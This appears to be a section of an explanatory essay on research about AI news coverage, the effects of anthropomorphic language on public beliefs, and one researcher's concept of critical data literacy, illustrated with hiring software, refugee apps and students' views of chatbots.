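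These results appear to clash with earlier research. Vicsek and colleagues cite *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet on British media by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), for the finding that business has heavily influenced coverage of AI. Critics say this trend plays down the risks.

The dates may explain part of the difference. AI coverage in the three American newspapers peaked in 2019 and was in a dip during the year Vicsek and colleagues studied. Nguyen and Hekman had also found that coverage became more critical over the preceding decade. The effect of nationality is harder to judge because nobody coded coverage from both countries in the same way. But the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 29 percentage points apart on benefits in the same country and year, so the choice of newspaper could easily matter more than the choice of country.

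Most of the disagreement probably comes from researchers measuring different things, either who gets to speak ("industry-led") or how extravagantly they speak ("hype"). In the American sample, 155 of the 208 articles quoted someone from a company, and those articles were more positive than average. The coverage was therefore largely industry-led but mostly free of hype.

This evidence doesn't settle how news coverage changed when it surged after ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies that found more emphasis on risk and one that found mostly positive coverage, and note that most analyses of the period used only headlines or parts of articles. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, which found a recurring idea that AI's impact is unavoidable, even though its course is uncertain. Counting benefits and harms would miss this idea,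 because an article can dwell on the harms of AI and still leave readers believing that nobody can stop it.

### Does the wording change what readers believe?

Critics of human-like language usually assume that it affects how the public sees AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. The researchers had prepared each set of articles in two versions with the same content, one with human-like language and one without. Where the first version read that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the second read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

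The wording made little or no difference. The researchers tracked 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers.

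To check that one reading session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers came away with a distinctly worse view of AI's impact on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but the result for beliefs about loss of control was inconclusive. Since explicit warnings didn't clearly change those beliefs, it is not very surprising that a change of verbs didn't either.

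A second experiment seems to show the opposite. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed three groups a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The result held up with 604 people nine months later.

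The two experiments are compatible because the researchers asked participants different questions. Chen and colleagues asked mainly whether AI has a mind, which Hou and colleagues never asked. Someone could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their opinion of safety testing. Hou and colleagues also kept the content of their two versions the same, while Chen and colleagues' videos differed in content as well as wording. The companion version told viewers that LLMs could be social partners.

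So the occasional "thinks" in a newspaper is probably a minor problem, at least for someone who reads it once. The friendly assistant that Nguyen and van Es described is closer to the companion video, so their concern about it has better support. In their second study, Chen and colleagues also found that people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. But participants in both experiments saw a single message from a researcher, while someone who uses ChatGPT every day gets the friendly "I" from the product itself for months.

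## What does he want people to understand about data and AI?

Nguyen wants people without technical training to understand what data-driven systems do to them, who gains from those systems, how to protect themselves and why the rules are a matter for democratic politics. He calls this critical data literacy. In his 2023 article on data risks, he judged the press by the same standard and complained that many reporters named a risk without explaining it.

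### Four things to know about hiring software

In that article, Nguyen defined critical data literacy as laypeople's conceptual knowledge of datafication and automation and their ability to form critical opinions about both. He divided it into four parts. To see what each involves, suppose a woman applies for a manager's job at a supermarket chain that uses software to screen and rank applicants.

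The first part is how data practices directly affect individuals' privacy, their data security and how fairly organisations treat them. If the vendor trained the software on the chain's past managers, most of them men with unbroken careers, it may rank the woman lower because she spent two years raising a child. The chain now also holds her address and work history, which a hacker could steal.

The second part is how organisations gain power and wealth through data, and what that means for a fair and open society. If the vendor sells the same software to ten other retailers, the gap in her career may count against her at all of them. Her application may help the vendor improve its product, while she never learns why she was rejected.

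Self-protection comes third. The applicant can leave out details the form doesn't require and ask the chain for a copy of the data it holds on her. In Europe she can often demand that a person review a decision that software made alone. But she probably can't refuse the software and still get the job.

The fourth part is democratic governance. Someone has to decide whether employers may use such software, whether they must tell applicants about it, and who checks it for bias. Nguyen wants citizens to treat these as political questions. He says earlier writers on data literacy mostly dealt with either the practical or the political side, and that his definition links the two.

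None of this requires much arithmetic. Sander (2020), in *What is critical big data literacy and how can it be implemented?*, had likewise argued that data literacy must go beyond the skills to use data. An analyst could calculate that the software shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women without asking whether the chain should use it. An applicant who couldn't do the calculation might still understand that software trained on past hiring decisions tends to repeat them.

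But numbers are harder to leave out than this suggests. Suppose the vendor advertises that its software is right 90% of the time. If only one applicant in ten is suitable, a program that rejects everybody is also right 90% of the time. Someone who can't see that will struggle to judge the advertisement, however critical they are of the company.

### From pandemic charts to refugee apps

Nguyen originally gave numbers a bigger place in data literacy. In *Mediatisation and datafication in the global COVID-19 pandemic* (Nguyen, 2021), a commentary first published in 2020, he counted reading and interpreting data as part of it. He argued that the pandemic made data literacy urgent because people were trying to understand the crisis through charts and statistics, and because lockdowns were moving work, teaching and friendship onto digital platforms that collected data on their users.

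He cited research suggesting that audiences may not understand logarithmic charts. On such a chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the number, usually by ten, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 cases looks as big as one from 1,000 to 10,000. A reader who mistakes it for an ordinary chart may think an epidemic is growing steadily when it is growing faster and faster.

Nguyen listed five risks: flawed or biased data, low data literacy, powerful organisations extending their reach, disputes over who owns data, and threats to people's freedom and security. Contact-tracing apps raised most of these. Governments hoped the apps would help contain infections, but the apps could give false alarms, and officials could reuse their records. He wrote, without citing sources, that American police had used such apps to monitor protesters and that data from similar apps had contributed to discrimination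 against LGBTQI+ people in South Korea. He still considered data essential for finding one's way in a crisis. The commentary argues from examples and presents no original data.

By 2022 his view of data literacy had moved away from numbers. In *Data Literacy as an Emerging Challenge in the Migration/Refugee Context*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) described it as "less concerned with numerical/statistical literacy" than with critical thinking about datafication. They examined ten apps and websites for refugees or the people who help them, as available in December 2020. They downloaded each app, registered, tried its functions and deleted the account, noting whenever it told them something about their data. They then read the terms and privacy policies.

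Nguyen and Nguyen could find no terms or policy for half of the services. All three services that addressed donors had one, compared with two of the seven aimed at refugees or at staff dealing with them. Part of this gap may be harmless, since several apps without a policy were little more than phrasebooks or collections of links. But the International Organization for Migration's translation app, made for conversations between migrants and border staff, also had none. People could use it to communicate highly sensitive information, and Nguyen and Nguyen could not tell whether it stored any.

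The policies that did exist were mostly long and hard to connect with what a user was doing in the app. Share the Meal, a United Nations donation app, had the clearest policy, but a user who wanted to fully understand how their data was used would also have had to read the policies of up to 22 software suppliers. Nguyen and Nguyen concluded that users needed data literacy to understand the policies, when the organisations could have used the policies to teach it. They recommended a short summary at registration, "data tutorials" for first-time users and, when someone deletes an account, a reminder of what data the organisation will keep.

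Nguyen and Nguyen did not present refugees as naive. Refugees often compare several sources before making a decision, because their survival can depend on it. But the researchers didn't interview any refugees, so they established what ten hand-picked services explained but not what their users understood.

### The black box as an excuse

A black box is a system whose inner workings outsiders can't see. In *The data subject and the myth of the 'black box'* (2024), Nguyen and Beijnon argued that big technology companies use this metaphor to make abuses of power look legitimate. They also argued that the companies reduce people to crude "data identities", and that the design of their platforms makes this seem normal. They think critical data literacy can help users resist, but that it depends on open communication, which they say most technology companies avoid.

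The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to distrust the metaphor but doesn't measure its effect on users. The criticism also fits some kinds of secrecy better than others. The vendor of the hiring software may be unable to explain why a neural network ranked one applicant fortieth, but it knows which records it used for training, what it set the software to predict and whether it ever compared the results for men and women. The vendor is using the metaphor as an excuse if it answers questions about those things by calling the software a black box.

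Nguyen had earlier put more weight on trust. *Sustainable data ecologies in the European City*, a page on the Dutch applied research website Publinova, describes the Dutch-funded project on how users perceive risk. The researchers planned to study public discussion of data, types of user and what organisations do, then advise both users and organisations on building lasting relationships. Publinova marks the project as finished but links no results to it. The COVID-19 commentary probably came out of this project, since Nguyen acknowledged that it was part of a larger one with the same funder. The Dutch Research Council also paid for the work with Beijnon.

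According to the project description, companies need to know what users expect in order to develop sustainable business models. In the paper with Beijnon, informed users resist exploitation. These aims can conflict, because someone who learns how an app makes money may well trust it less, and a company benefits from trust even when it doesn't deserve it.

### What he asks of journalists, organisations and regulators

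Nguyen advises journalists to show what a system does to particular people in a particular setting, "without hype or hysteria". He singled out two kinds of article as useful. One explains how data practices become political issues and what regulation could do about them. The other tells readers how to protect themselves, for example by changing their privacy settings. Such advice goes out of date whenever a company changes its product, so he wants newspapers to keep following these services and updating their readers.

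Journalists need to be data literate themselves to do this. Nguyen thinks specialist technology reporters are mostly well equipped, but researchers know too little about other journalists. This matters because stories about data now appear on the politics, business and sports pages, where the reporter may have no technical background.

He asks any organisation that handles data to work out which risks apply to its service, who they are most likely to harm, what it is doing about them and how to explain this to different groups. The supermarket chain might have to tell applicants that its software could mark down people with career breaks and that a manager reads every application the software rejects, rather than just promise to take fairness seriously.

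But an organisation has little reason to volunteer an unflattering answer. Nguyen leaves that problem to regulators, who he says "may then want to consider" how to hold organisations accountable for providing the information, but he doesn't propose a particular law, inspection or penalty. This is the least developed part of his advice, although much of the rest depends on it. If nobody checks the chain's statement, an applicant who reads it carefully may still be misinformed.

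### Does critical news make readers more literate?

Nguyen says only that news *can* contribute to critical data literacy, alongside education and personal experience. His news studies examined articles, not readers, so they can't show how much anyone learned. He also acknowledges that many people affected by datafication aren't interested in critical news about it, and that some who read it won't become more critical.

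Sander (2020), in *Critical big data literacy tools*, offers some indirect evidence from online resources designed to teach people about big data. Interactive resources had a positive effect, but the longer-term results were mixed, and the effect wore off quickly for some users. A news article that mentions privacy in passing would presumably have less effect than material made for teaching, but a newspaper can return to the subject every week.

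The articles on catastrophic risks in Hou and colleagues' study changed readers' opinions of AI, but readers can become more worried about it without understanding it better.

A survey showing that regular news readers know more about AI wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who already know about AI probably read more about it. A better test would give some people an article that explains how hiring software works and others an article that only calls it biased. Weeks later, researchers could ask both groups what the software does and what an applicant can do about it.

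Such a test also shouldn't treat hostility as a sign of literacy. A reader might learn how the chain's software works and decide that it is fairer than the chain's managers. Nguyen found articles presenting AI as a remedy for human prejudice in hiring, and a well-informed reader could reasonably agree with them. His definition requires the ability to form critical opinions, but those opinions shouldn't always have to be negative.

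### Asking students, teachers and livestream communities

Nguyen has more recently studied people's views directly. In *"Sacks of Horseshit" or "Knowledgeable Teaching Assistants"?*, Nguyen, van Es and van Lambalgen (2026) used several methods to examine how students and educators at Utrecht University see generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The two phrases in the title suggest how widely views differed. They argue that universities need to understand such views to make informed decisions about the technology. They also hold that "AI imaginaries", shared pictures of what AI is and will become, shape people's opinions of it.

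A policy that suits someone who sees the chatbot as a teaching assistant will probably annoy someone who thinks it produces rubbish. Either could be right about a particular task, since a chatbot that explains a statistical test well may still invent a reference. A literate user would need to know when to rely on it, and an overall opinion of AI helps little with that.

Two studies from 2025 in Utrecht University's list of his publications cover narrower groups. Encheva, van Es and Nguyen examined how humanities master's students see the use of generative AI and how it affects relationships in higher education. Gutierrez, Nguyen and van Es explored the visions of technology and society that circulate in communities formed around AI livestreams. Their title raises the question of whether AI is a "tool, companion or a catalyst force".

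Critical data literacy applies differently to students, because they usually choose to use ChatGPT and benefit from it, whereas the job applicant has the software imposed on her. To protect themselves, students therefore need to check the chatbot's answers and notice when it is doing the work that the assignment was meant to teach, as well as guard their personal data. The 2023 definition barely covers the first two. Nguyen now lists "Critical AI Literacy" next to critical data literacy among his research interests, according to Utrecht University.
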